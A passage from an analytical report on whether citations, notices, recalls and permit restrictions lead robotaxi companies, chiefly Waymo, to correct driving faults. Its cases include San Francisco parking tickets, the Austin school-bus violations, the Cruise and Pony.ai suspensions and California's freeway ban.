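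The notice rules do not specify how many notices should lead to a restriction. If the DMV chose to escalate when a violation recurs after a supposed fix, rather than after a certain number of notices, it could already demand the software version and list of similar incidents it would need.

San Francisco had raised more practical objections a year earlier. In comments on the draft rules, prepared with the police and fire departments, the city's transportation agency asked the DMV to make a notice as easy to issue as an ordinary ticket (SFMTA, 2025). The draft form relied on written descriptions but left little room for them, whereas San Francisco's officers work faster with a mix of checkboxes and open fields. It was also unclear how an officer could tell whether the system or a person behind the wheel had been driving, since the system might have been on during the violation and off by the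 time of the stop. California DMV's *Law Enforcement Resources* tells police agencies to request the forms on letterhead by mail, fax or email, and warns that they may not be available.

SFMTA also wanted companies to send the DMV monthly reports of citations from automated cameras, which catch speeding, red-light running and driving in transit lanes. The final notice procedure covers only violations that a police officer observes, which makes recurrence harder to measure. A fixed camera records violations by any car that passes it, so the DMV could calculate a rate of violations per passage if it knew how often a fleet drove by. The number of police notices depends partly on where officers are and whether they think the form is worth filling in.

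### What has happened since July 2026

There is no known count of the notices issued so far, no known breakdown by violation, and no known case in which a notice led to a documented software change. In *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, Maxwell (2026) described the procedure more than four months after it took effect but did not say how many notices had been issued. The California DMV should have the figures, since it lists notices among the data covered by its new reporting rules. The rules also cover miles driven, so the department could calculate each company's notices per million miles and check whether the rate falls after a software update.

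The DMV's November 2026 decision to bar Waymo from California freeways doesn't show whether notices matter. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, attributes the order to repeated incursions into construction zones and does not mention whether police had issued notices for them. The DMV could have acted without any, because its regulations let it demand information based on a credible report from another agency or the public.

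Outside California, police in Austin and Atlanta have issued Waymo ordinary citations over school buses. These citations carry a fine, which California's notice does not. They also leave local courts to decide what to do when a company ignores a penalty meant for a person, which is the problem Jasperson described.

### Parking tickets in San Francisco

Parking tickets are the longest public record of what happens when a city repeatedly fines a driverless fleet. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports figures obtained from the city. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024 (11 a week), 4,178 in 2025 (80 a week) and 4,131 between January 1 and July 19, 2026 (145 a week).

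The company was adding cars over the same period. It had more than 800 in the Bay Area in August 2025 and more than 1,200 about a year later, an increase of roughly half, while weekly tickets rose by about 80%. The fleet figures cover a larger area and different dates than the ticket figures, so they can't show that individual cars were parking worse, though there is no sign that their parking improved.

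Fines came to $957,008 from January 2025 to mid-July 2026, or about $115 per ticket, close to the 2024 average of $110. Waymo was providing more than a million trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly paper. At that volume, San Francisco's parking fines for 2025 averaged about 4 cents a trip. Many of those trips were in Los Angeles, but if only half were in the San Francisco area, the average would still be about 8 cents. A company could easily treat that as a cost of picking up passengers, much as the Haifa parents treated the day-care fine as the price of arriving late.

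Maxwell reports that 2,038 of the tickets, about a quarter, were for stopping in spaces meant for specific vehicles such as tour buses. A single stretch near Pier 39, at 85 North Point Street, accounted for 577, an average of one a day over the period.

If the problem was where the cars stopped, Waymo probably didn't need to retrain a model to correct it, and marking the curb as off limits in the cars' stored map might have been enough. The published figures don't show when police or parking officers wrote those 577 tickets, so the company may have corrected the problem partway through the period they cover. It may also have decided that taking riders to a legal space farther away was worse for business than paying the fines. Waymo's spokesperson, Chris Bonelli, told reporters that the company pays through a city program for fleets and is working to improve its parking. If those tickets go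 to an accounts department, engineers may never look at them.

This parking record is the best available support for the view that citations are too small to matter. It is not a controlled test, since nobody knows how the cars would have parked without the fines. Parking violations are also less dangerous than running a red light, and a company might respond differently to a citation it saw as a threat to its permit. Still, it would be hard to argue from the parking record alone that frequent small fines reduce violations.

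### What a citation is worth as data

A citation could still be useful to a company that ignores the fine. Suppose an officer reports a car for running a red light at 9:14 p.m. at a particular junction. With just the license plate and the time, engineers can find the car's log, which should show what the sensors recorded, what the software detected and which path it chose. They can check whether the officer was right and, if so, replay the scene in a simulator to see whether the car runs the light again with the current software.

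If the engineers can reproduce the fault, they can use the scene in two ways. They can make it a test that every future release must pass before it goes out to the fleet. This doesn't change how the cars drive today, but it helps keep the fault from coming back. They can also make it a training example by pairing the scene with the correct response, stopping at the line, and using the pair to adjust the model's parameters. One example would probably make little difference to a large model, so the engineers would do better to search their logs for similar scenes and train on all of them.

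California's notice procedure does not require a company to take any of these steps. The DMV can ask what a company did to prevent another violation, but the company might accurately answer that it set its cars to avoid the junction.

Another objection is that the company will usually know about the event already. Waymo, for instance, found the September 2025 school-bus violation through its own monitoring, without a police citation. This is a good argument, but it rests largely on Waymo's account of that monitoring, and outsiders cannot count the violations it missed.

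A monitor can also share the mistakes of the software it checks. If the stored map wrongly permits a U-turn at a junction, the car will make the turn and a monitor that relies on the same map will not flag it, but an officer who can read the sign will notice the violation. A company is therefore likely to learn most from citations when its software has misinterpreted the law or the scene. It learns very little from them when it has already received hundreds for the same place, as at Pier 39.

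The California DMV can probably learn more from notices than the companies can. Until the 2026 rules, it heard about cars stalled in traffic only through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly paper. When the DMV announced the rules, it said notices would make companies' compliance with traffic law more visible. Each notice is a dated account by someone outside the company, which the DMV can compare with the company's own list of incidents. That comparison will only work if officers keep writing notices. If they decide that notices have no effect and stop writing them, the count will fall even though the cars' driving hasn't changed.

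## The school-bus violations in Austin and Atlanta

By March 2026, police at Austin's school district had sent Waymo 25 tickets for passing stopped school buses, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In the same school year, NHTSA opened an investigation, Waymo updated its software and filed a recall, and the district lent the company buses to collect data. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after each of these steps, though less often. The district filmed the violations and NHTSA published some of the correspondence, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most.

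### How the violations came to light

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off and passing the extended stop arm. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* includes Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible.

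NHTSA opened its investigation, PE25013, on October 17. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

Waymo's cars had also illegally passed school buses in Austin, but no bus driver there had reported a problem with them. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district checked its own camera footage because of the Atlanta case. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses have cameras. Software flags a suspected violation, staff at the contractor BusPatrol screen the video, and the district's police confirm the offence and mail a $300 ticket to the car's registered owner. This process handles violations one at a time, which may be why the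 district ticketed the same company repeatedly before anyone noticed a pattern.

By October the cameras had recorded 12 violations. On October 29 a lawyer for the district wrote to Waymo, asking it to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, the equivalent of seven tickets. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, later told The Texas Tribune that Waymo had paid every ticket on time, so those seven may not have been due yet.

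### The cause Waymo found

Waymo blamed the violations on a new prediction method in its August 2025 release, which led cars that had stopped for a school bus to classify themselves as blocking the bus and drive on. In recall filing 25E084, which NHTSA published, the company said that its sensors could detect pedestrians throughout and that it knew of no collisions.

The first event that Waymo attributes to this fault happened on September 22, the same day as the Atlanta incident, but the filing does not connect the two. Waymo also linked the fault to 12 later citations, dated from September 25 to November 14. It installed the correction between November 5 and November 17.

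It is hard to tell how much the tickets contributed to the update. The district's October 29 letter reached Waymo one day before the company approved the update, too late to have prompted the engineering work. Earlier tickets and NHTSA's inquiries may have contributed, though the filing doesn't attribute the update to either.

The fault also explains only some of the violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district counted 19 between August 19 and November 14. Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's violations either had another cause or were missed in its analysis. The district recorded violations from the first week of school, about a month before the first event that Waymo blames on the August release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad,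 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026. Some of those may also have come before the release.

Waymo's engineers may have suspected this, because the November update included other changes to how the cars behave around stopped school buses. The filing does not describe those changes.

### A refused limit and a recall

On November 5, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to the district that it had updated its software to improve performance around school buses. The district's lawyers replied on November 20 with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), which listed five violations since Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

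The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. This tighter operating limit would have worked whatever the cause of the violations. It would also have taken away about eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours, while the tickets were costing Waymo roughly $450 a week.

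Waymo refused, saying the update had already improved its cars' behavior enough. The district had no permit it could suspend, and The Texas Tribune notes that Texas has barred even cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman accused the company of choosing to leave children in avoidable danger.

NHTSA had more leverage. On November 24, Topka (2025), the head of its defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped operating during the hours the district named, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for it. Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall. The next day, the agency sent a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), and warned that failing to answer could bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation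 per day, about 93 times the amount of one Austin ticket.

Waymo announced the recall on December 5. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) described it as a response to the federal investigation. Waymo had finished installing the fix on November 17, so the recall did not change how any car drove. It did commit Waymo to a public account of the fault and a date by which every car had the fix. NHTSA later used that date to judge whether the fix had worked.

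### Before, during and after the rollout

Waymo had not finished installing the update when the five November violations happened, so some or all of the five cars may have been running the old software. The latest violation was on November 14, three days before the rollout ended, and Waymo linked a citation of that date to the old fault. The district treated the five violations as proof that the update had failed. The rollout had only just begun when Waymo wrote to the district on November 5, but the letter gave the district reason to expect more progress.

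Violations after November 17 are better evidence about the update. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that on December 1 a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports more violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, which brought the district's count to 24. Another, on January 14, involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one on March 25.

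| Period | Dates | Known violations in Austin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | August 19 to November 4, 2025 | 14 | 1.3 a week |
| During the rollout | November 5 to 17, 2025 | 5 | 2.7 a week |
| After the rollout | November 18, 2025, to March 25, 2026 | 7 | 0.4 a week |

School holidays make the last figure look better than it should. Excluding four weeks of holidays gives about one violation every two weeks of term, still well under half the rate before the update. Austin's count supports Waymo's statement in January that it had seen "material improvement", but the cars still had a problem, since seven violations happened after every car had the remedy.

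Pickford told The Texas Tribune, "The Waymos were not learning, and that was concerning to us." That was a fair complaint in the autumn, because the cars could not improve until Waymo changed their software. By March, the fleet had improved but was still not reliable.

### Which causes retraining could reach

Waymo has not said whether it retrained any model because of the school-bus violations. The public descriptions suggest at least four causes, and retraining would help with some more than others.

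The fault behind the recall began when the prediction model wrongly concluded that a car waiting beside a loading bus was in the way. Waymo's remedy changed what the software does after reaching that conclusion. This was probably the best choice for an urgent fix, because it works even when the prediction is wrong. Engineers could instead have trained the model on more scenes of cars waiting correctly beside a loading bus. That would have made the mistake less frequent, but each remaining mistake could still have sent a car past a bus.

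Some cars may have recognized the bus's signals too late or not at all. In several videos that NewsNation describes, a Waymo car drove past the first stop arm on a bus, then stopped abruptly alongside the bus before reaching the second. A car that had already stopped and then moved to get out of the way would behave differently. Retraining is the natural remedy for poor recognition, especially since school buses have lights that differ in design and timing.

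In early December the district helped Waymo collect data it could use for this purpose. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for the district, told School Transportation News that he had offered the company a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and the session lasted four hours. The company later described the session as a collaborative data collection covering various light patterns and conditions.

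Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards. These are weak evidence against retraining, because Waymo said in mid-January that it was still reviewing the data it had gathered. The cars that passed buses in December were therefore probably not running software trained on that data. A later release would be a better test of the session, though data from parked buses might not carry over to busy streets.

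In Atlanta, if Waymo's account is right, the lights and stop sign were out of the car's view, so more training on light patterns would not help. Engineers could instead train the software to treat a stopped school bus with children beside it as a reason to wait, even when no signals are visible. They could also write a rule that a car must never drive around the front of a stopped school bus. The rule would be easier to check, but it might leave a car waiting a long time behind an empty bus parked across a driveway.

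The January 12 violation followed a remote worker's wrong answer to a question from the Waymo car's software. According to the NTSB account, the car had been the first vehicle to stop, and it had stayed put while four others passed the bus. Retraining the driving model would not have corrected the worker's answer. But the software asked only because it was unsure, so better recognition might have made the question unnecessary.

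The NTSB opened its investigation on January 23 and is also looking at the other Austin incidents. It cannot penalize Waymo, but it intends to determine the probable cause and issue safety recommendations. If it determines the cause of each violation separately, outsiders will have a much better idea of how many came from each kind of failure.

### Do human drivers learn faster?

Pickford also compared Waymo with human drivers, telling FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of those ticketed for passing a school bus in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Waymo had received 24 by then. He acknowledged that Waymo's tickets were a small share of the more than 7,000 the district had issued, but the difference in repeat offending still looks damning.

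As noted earlier, a fleet meets far more stopped buses than any one person does, and a short calculation shows how much this matters. Let r be the chance that a driver illegally passes a given stopped bus, and let m be the number of stopped buses that driver meets after the first ticket. If each encounter is independent, the chance of at least one more violation is

1 − (1 − r)^m

The figures below are invented. They assume that a person meets ten stopped buses in the rest of the semester, and that each car in a fleet of 100 meets two per school day for 12 weeks, for a fleet total of 12,000 encounters.

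| | One ticketed person | Fleet, equally careful | Fleet, ten times as careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped buses met | 10 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Chance of passing each one illegally | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Further violations expected | 0.02 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one more | 2% | Over 99.9% | 91% |

A fleet as careful as the person is almost certain to reoffend, and one ten times as careful probably will too. To have the same 98% chance of a clean record, the fleet could pass only about one in every 600,000 stopped buses. That may be a reasonable goal for a company whose cars all run the same driving software, but no human driver has to meet it.

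The same arithmetic weakens the claim that people learn from these tickets. The person in the table drives no better after the ticket than before, yet has a 98% chance of not getting another. Unlike the Czech study of speeding tickets, Austin's figure has no comparison group. Also, somebody who got a ticket just before the winter break had only a few days to get a second.

Harris (2026) also calls the fine an effective deterrent because only 1% of ticketed drivers reoffend. A fall in total violations would be better evidence. School Transportation News reports that the district used to see 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and now sees a little over 7,000. But according to NewsNation, when Waymo's total was 19, the district had already mailed more than 6,700 tickets since August. If so, the 7,000 figure probably covers about half a school year, and violations may not have fallen.

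In the School Transportation News version of his article, Harris also compares violations per vehicle. About one in 263 ordinary vehicles in the Austin area had illegally passed a bus, against one in four of Waymo's, which numbered just over 100. This comparison accounts for fleet size but not for how often each vehicle meets a stopped bus. A robotaxi works all day in the city, while a family car may spend most school mornings in a garage. Waymo's rate is about 66 times the ordinary rate, but that gap would disappear if each Waymo car met 66 times as many stopped buses as the average vehicle in the region, which is possible if many of those vehicles rarely meet one.

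None of this shows that Waymo's cars are as careful as people. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that he was confident they outperformed human drivers, but he did not give a rate for the cars or for human drivers. "Encounters" might also include moving buses, which cars do not have to stop for. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year by all drivers in the United States, but that can't be turned into a rate either, because nobody knows how many times drivers stopped as they should.

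In December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, with an answer due by January 20, 2026. There is no known public figure for these encounters. The Austin district could estimate the violation rate for human drivers itself if its bus cameras also film the drivers who stop. Staff could count those drivers in a sample of recordings and compare that count with the number of violations on the same routes.

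Even a low rate of violations per encounter would not fully answer the district's complaint, because the risk to children at a bus stop depends on how many cars pass illegally. If Waymo's fleet doubles in size without improving, the risk from its cars doubles too. Waymo can also correct all of its cars with one software release, which is a good reason to expect more of it after a warning than of an individual driver.

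### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency will also examine what caused the incidents after November 17, 2025. Those make up most of the incidents it has identified.

That does not match the public record in Austin, where only seven of 26 known violations came after that date. NHTSA must have counted many incidents that are not on the Austin list. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency's summary table shows eight citations from the Austin district, but that the number of incidents from Waymo and the total are confidential. Many of the later incidents may therefore come from Waymo's own logs.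 Some may also have happened in other cities. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week in January that it had no documented violations, but Waymo says it had driven over three times as many miles there as in Austin by March, so there may have been violations in Los Angeles that nobody recorded.

Most of the violations could also have come after the fix even if it worked fairly well, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the fleet committed ten violations a week during the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November, for a total of 90. If the update then cut this to three a week, there would still be 105 over the next 35 weeks of term. More than half of the violations would have come after an update that reduced the weekly rate by 70%. The agency's finding shows that the behavior continued, but it can't show whether a car meeting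 a stopped bus became less likely to pass it.

Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, specifies that Waymo meant school-bus citations. Waymo's claim is consistent with the Austin violation of March 25, but nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed it.

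Having no violations from late March to early November would be impressive, if true. That period included about 20 weeks of school, not counting the summer break. At the earlier pace of one violation every two weeks, Austin alone should have recorded about ten, and the chance of recording none by luck would be far below one in a thousand. Waymo's cars also kept driving there. They covered 5.3 million driverless miles in Austin between March and June 2026, based on a comparison of the company's mileage totals for those months. That is a third as many as in all their time there before.

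The lack of citations doesn't show what changed. Waymo may have retrained its recognition models on the December data, written stricter rules, given remote workers new instructions or routed cars away from school buses. Police can also cite only the violations they record, and most cities may not film their buses as thoroughly as Austin does. NHTSA can check the claim against Waymo's logs and press the company for another recall if it concludes that the November update was inadequate.

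## Permit restrictions and suspensions

California's DMV can order self-driving cars off the road through its permits. Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding buses, and Waymo refused. The DMV restricted or withdrew the permits of Pony.ai in 2021, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026. Each order quickly took cars off some or all roads. It is harder to tell whether the cars drove better afterwards, partly because Pony.ai and Cruise did not return to driverless service in the state.

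### California's powers before and after April 2026

Under the rules California adopted in 2018, the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no milder sanction. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV had acted against only Pony.ai and Cruise by June 2026, although 36 companies held permits to test with a human driver.

Under new rules that took effect on April 28, 2026, the DMV can cut the number of cars a company runs in an area, shorten its hours, or restrict the places, road types or weather in which its cars operate. It can also require a test driver or support worker on board under certain conditions. A company risks action against its permit if it ignores a DMV request for information or if its cars enter an area that local officials have closed in an emergency, Sierra Daily News reports.

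These tools reduce exposure to a hazard in different ways. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 freeway closures a week and drives into one in 500 of them, or two a week. If the DMV halves the fleet, the number should fall to about one. If it bans the fleet from freeways, the number falls to zero. If it requires a trained person in every car, the software will still make both mistakes, but somebody will be there to brake. None of these restrictions changes the software's error rate of one in 500. But with a person on board, the cars keep collecting examples of the situation they handle badly, which the company can use to retrain its model.

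A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the underlying deficiencies, which gives the company a reason to correct the behavior soon. But that data might describe a retrained model, better information on road closures or new instructions for remote staff.

### Pony.ai and three cars

In October 2021, a rounding discrepancy shut down a Pony.ai car's driving system, and the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV "swiftly" revoked the company's permit, but "suspended" may be more accurate because the department later gave it back.

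Pony.ai corrected the code immediately after the crash. Its recall covered three vehicles. NHTSA accepted the correction as sufficient and saw no need to keep them off the road permanently, but the DMV did not reinstate the permit until late 2022, about a year later, and only with a safety driver in the car. If that chronology is right, losing the permit can't have done much to produce the fix. Engineers had a crash, a log and a specific bug, and would probably have corrected it anyway.

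The DMV suspended the company a second time, over its test drivers. The Assembly paper is unclear on the details, but the problem seems to have been drivers with safety violations on their driving records. A software update could not have fixed that. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California, so it ran no later driverless service there in which the bug might have reappeared.

### Cruise before and after the dragging crash

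In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV could have suspended the permit, but it considered that too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. This reduced the number of cars that could get in the way of a fire truck, but didn't make each remaining car less likely to do so.

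On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then started moving again and dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV later accused Cruise of misrepresenting the crash. According to the California State Assembly paper, the company allegedly paused the crash video before it showed the dragging.

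On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to offer driverless rides to the public and to test without a driver (Automotive Fleet, *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco*, 2023). Cruise could still test with safety drivers (Dnistran, *California Suspends GM’s Cruise Robotaxis Citing Safety Risks*, 2023). The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

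Those reasons call for different remedies. Cruise addressed the driving fault in November 2023 by recalling 950 cars for a software update. The old software had misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, and the update was meant to keep a car still after a similar collision. A software update could not address the misrepresentation, because the DMV had to be able to trust what Cruise told it about the update.

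In 2024, after the suspension, Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case brought by the Justice Department. All three were for withholding or misreporting information about the crash rather than for the driving. This fits the advice from deterrence theory to penalize concealment separately, but the fines totaled about $2.1 million, far less than the suspension had already cost the company.

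In August 2024, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard, after Cruise issued another software recall. Cruise never regained its California permit to operate without a human driver, so the software changes from the two recalls were never really tested in driverless service there. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and now uses the technology in a driver-assistance system for private cars.

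### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's case is the most informative of the three because only Waymo has returned to the same roads with corrected software. Its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026, stopped using freeways, and then drove into closed lanes again after returning with the update.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Waymo's freeway service |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned closures in Phoenix | Restricted after April 20, then restored |
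| May 18 | Seven cars enter coned-off lanes in the Bay Area | Paused from May 19 |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs the remedy for recall 26E035 | Begins to resume on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents | Continues |
| November 6 | Waymo updates its software again | Continues |
| November 9 | Three cars enter coned-off lanes | Continues |
| November 11 | DMV bans Waymo from California freeways | Stops in California, then nationwide |
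| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls | Still stopped |

After the Phoenix entries, Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews events on the road, restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced "operational mitigations". Waymo described these to NHTSA only as better awareness of and response to freeway closures. The mitigations evidently weren't enough. The Phoenix cars had driven past signs on ramps into planned closures, which a good list of roadworks might have prevented. The Bay Area cars drove between cones from an adjacent open lane. Police pursued one of them while it had a couple on board, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

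Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that this was a pattern. With flooded roads, school buses and now construction zones, Waymo had made a quick fix, kept operating, seen more incidents and only then filed a recall. Koopman thought the company should have investigated as soon as the first car entered a closure on April 11. He also doubted that restrictions of this kind can work well, because they require a company to track every hazard on its roads as it appears. The criticism is strongest for the April fix, which failed within a month. Koopman asked more tentatively whether greater reliance on end-to-end machine learning has made faults harder to correct, and Waymo's recall filings don't settle that question.

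### The pause Waymo chose

On May 19, the day after the Bay Area entries, the committee restricted freeway driving again. The pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The Miami Herald reports that Waymo was also working on how its cars handled flooded roads. In eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, a Waymo representative called both the pause and the recall voluntary. The DMV had gained its new powers three weeks earlier.

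Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on June 8. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) dated Waymo's report to June 12, but the published filing is dated June 17. In that version, Waymo said it would update the filing once it had deployed a remedy. Its amended filing of July 2 shows that it had begun installing one on June 16. All 3,871 affected cars had the new software by June 29.

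Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, four days before the last car had the update. Presumably only updated cars went back at first, though the company did not specify this. The local news report *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July. Both dates could be right if Waymo reopened its markets in stages.

The pause lasted 37 days, counting to June 25, and Waymo decided when to end it. Waymo had good reason to be careful, since another incident would be embarrassing and might lead the DMV to intervene. It also had customers waiting, and eWeek notes that before Waymo had freeway access, people in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained about how long its cars took to cross the city. No regulator is known to have tested the new software or approved the return.

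### Comparing the spring and autumn entries

According to Rivers' account of the November recall documents, Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, for a total of 11, compared with 13 in the spring. These figures aren't enough to show that the June remedy made a slight improvement.

The two totals may not count the same thing. In the spring Waymo counted each car, so seven cars in the same Bay Area roadworks counted as seven events. Some of the eight autumn "incidents" may have involved several cars. Potter reports that three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, and the recall documents describe three cars entering coned-off lanes on November 9. These may be different groups of cars, or the same group with a wrong date in one account. The total of 11 comes from Waymo's filing and is the same either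 way.

The spring entries span 38 days and the autumn entries 40, but Waymo restricted its freeway service for part of the spring period. There is no known public figure for how many miles its cars drove on freeways or how many closures they passed in either season. The fleet counts don't help much. The June recall covered 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, the ones capable of driverless freeway trips. The November recall covered 4,488 cars with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, which appears to be the whole fleet. The difference of 617 therefore reflects both fleet growth and a change in which cars Waymo counted.

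All 13 spring entries happened on three dates. Cars that share software and meet the same arrangement of cones are likely to make the same mistake, so the 13 entries could reflect as few as three badly handled closures. An engineer would want to know how many different closures the cars misjudged, while a construction worker would care more about the number of cars.

There are no listed entries between June 25 and the end of September, a stretch of 98 days. If Waymo's cars did stay out of closures all summer, the June remedy may have worked until something changed, such as a later software release or a new kind of closure. The August 2025 release had a similar effect with school buses. But the count in the November filing may start in October, which would also explain the gap.

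In June, Waymo blamed a failure to recognize construction zones, wrong priorities, or both. In the November filing, which Wilkins quotes, the problem is "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Both descriptions include recognition, which suggests that the June update had not fixed that problem. Retraining is therefore a likely next step, but Waymo has not disclosed its plans.

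Waymo's November 6 update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which suggests steering cars away from closures more than improving their ability to detect them. Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked with cones. Koopman had counted three failed quick fixes by June, and this appears to be a fourth, unless the update had not yet reached those cars.

### The ban California imposed

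On November 11, the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits to keep its driverless cars off every freeway in the state. It cited the Burlingame entries and an incident on Interstate 280 on November 6, when a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions after May 18.

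The order is narrow compared with what happened to Cruise. Waymo could keep operating on surface streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week nationwide. It could also keep testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, Potter reports. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV would have had to either suspend the whole service or negotiate, as it did with Cruise in August 2023.

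Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California's DMV has no authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas, but the cars there presumably had the same fault. Waymo would have found it hard to defend a crash in a Phoenix construction zone a week after a regulator had called the same behavior an imminent hazard. One state's order can therefore affect a whole fleet, at least when that state's market is too important for the company to ignore.

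Two recalls followed on November 19. One covered closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy for that problem and kept its cars off freeways as a temporary one. The other covered intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo had finished updating its software for this on November 6, so the recall recorded a change it had already made.

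Waymo was still off the freeways on November 30, when Rivers reported that the company had no permanent fix for the closed lanes. There was no sign by then that the DMV had lifted its ban.

### What Waymo has to prove

Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating limits. The department will review the company's corrective measures and can keep the ban in place if it finds them inadequate. It has given no timetable.

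The main difference from the pause in May is who judges the fix. Both measures took cars off freeways immediately, but in June Waymo judged its own fix, and now someone else has to be convinced. The condition requires the cars to respond properly but doesn't prescribe a method, so Waymo can retrain its models, rewrite its priorities or do both. A vague condition could still let a weak fix through, and the DMV hasn't published a pass mark.

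The arithmetic used earlier for repeat school-bus violations also shows roughly how much evidence Waymo would need. If a car enters a fraction r of the closures it encounters, its chance of entering none of n closures is (1 − r)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs about 3/r closures without a mistake, enough to bring that chance below 5%. Showing that cars enter fewer than one closure in 100 takes about 300 closures without a mistake, and fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If test cars encountered 50 closures a night, an invented figure, the second test would take 60 nights.

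Even that might not be enough for a large fleet. If Waymo's cars met 1,000 closures a week, an error rate of one in 1,000 would still put a car among construction workers once a week on average. The calculation also assumes that the closures are independent. The clusters in Waymo's record suggest that passing the same cones 3,000 times would prove very little. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the company changes the relevant software.

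Simulation could reduce the number of nights of road testing, since engineers can vary the cones, signs and lighting in thousands of ways. But it can only test the variations they think of. Waymo's failed fixes had presumably passed simulation too, so simulated results from the company alone would be a weak basis for lifting the ban. Test drives with specialists are better, if the company reports every time a specialist had to take over and the DMV helps choose which closures the cars visit.

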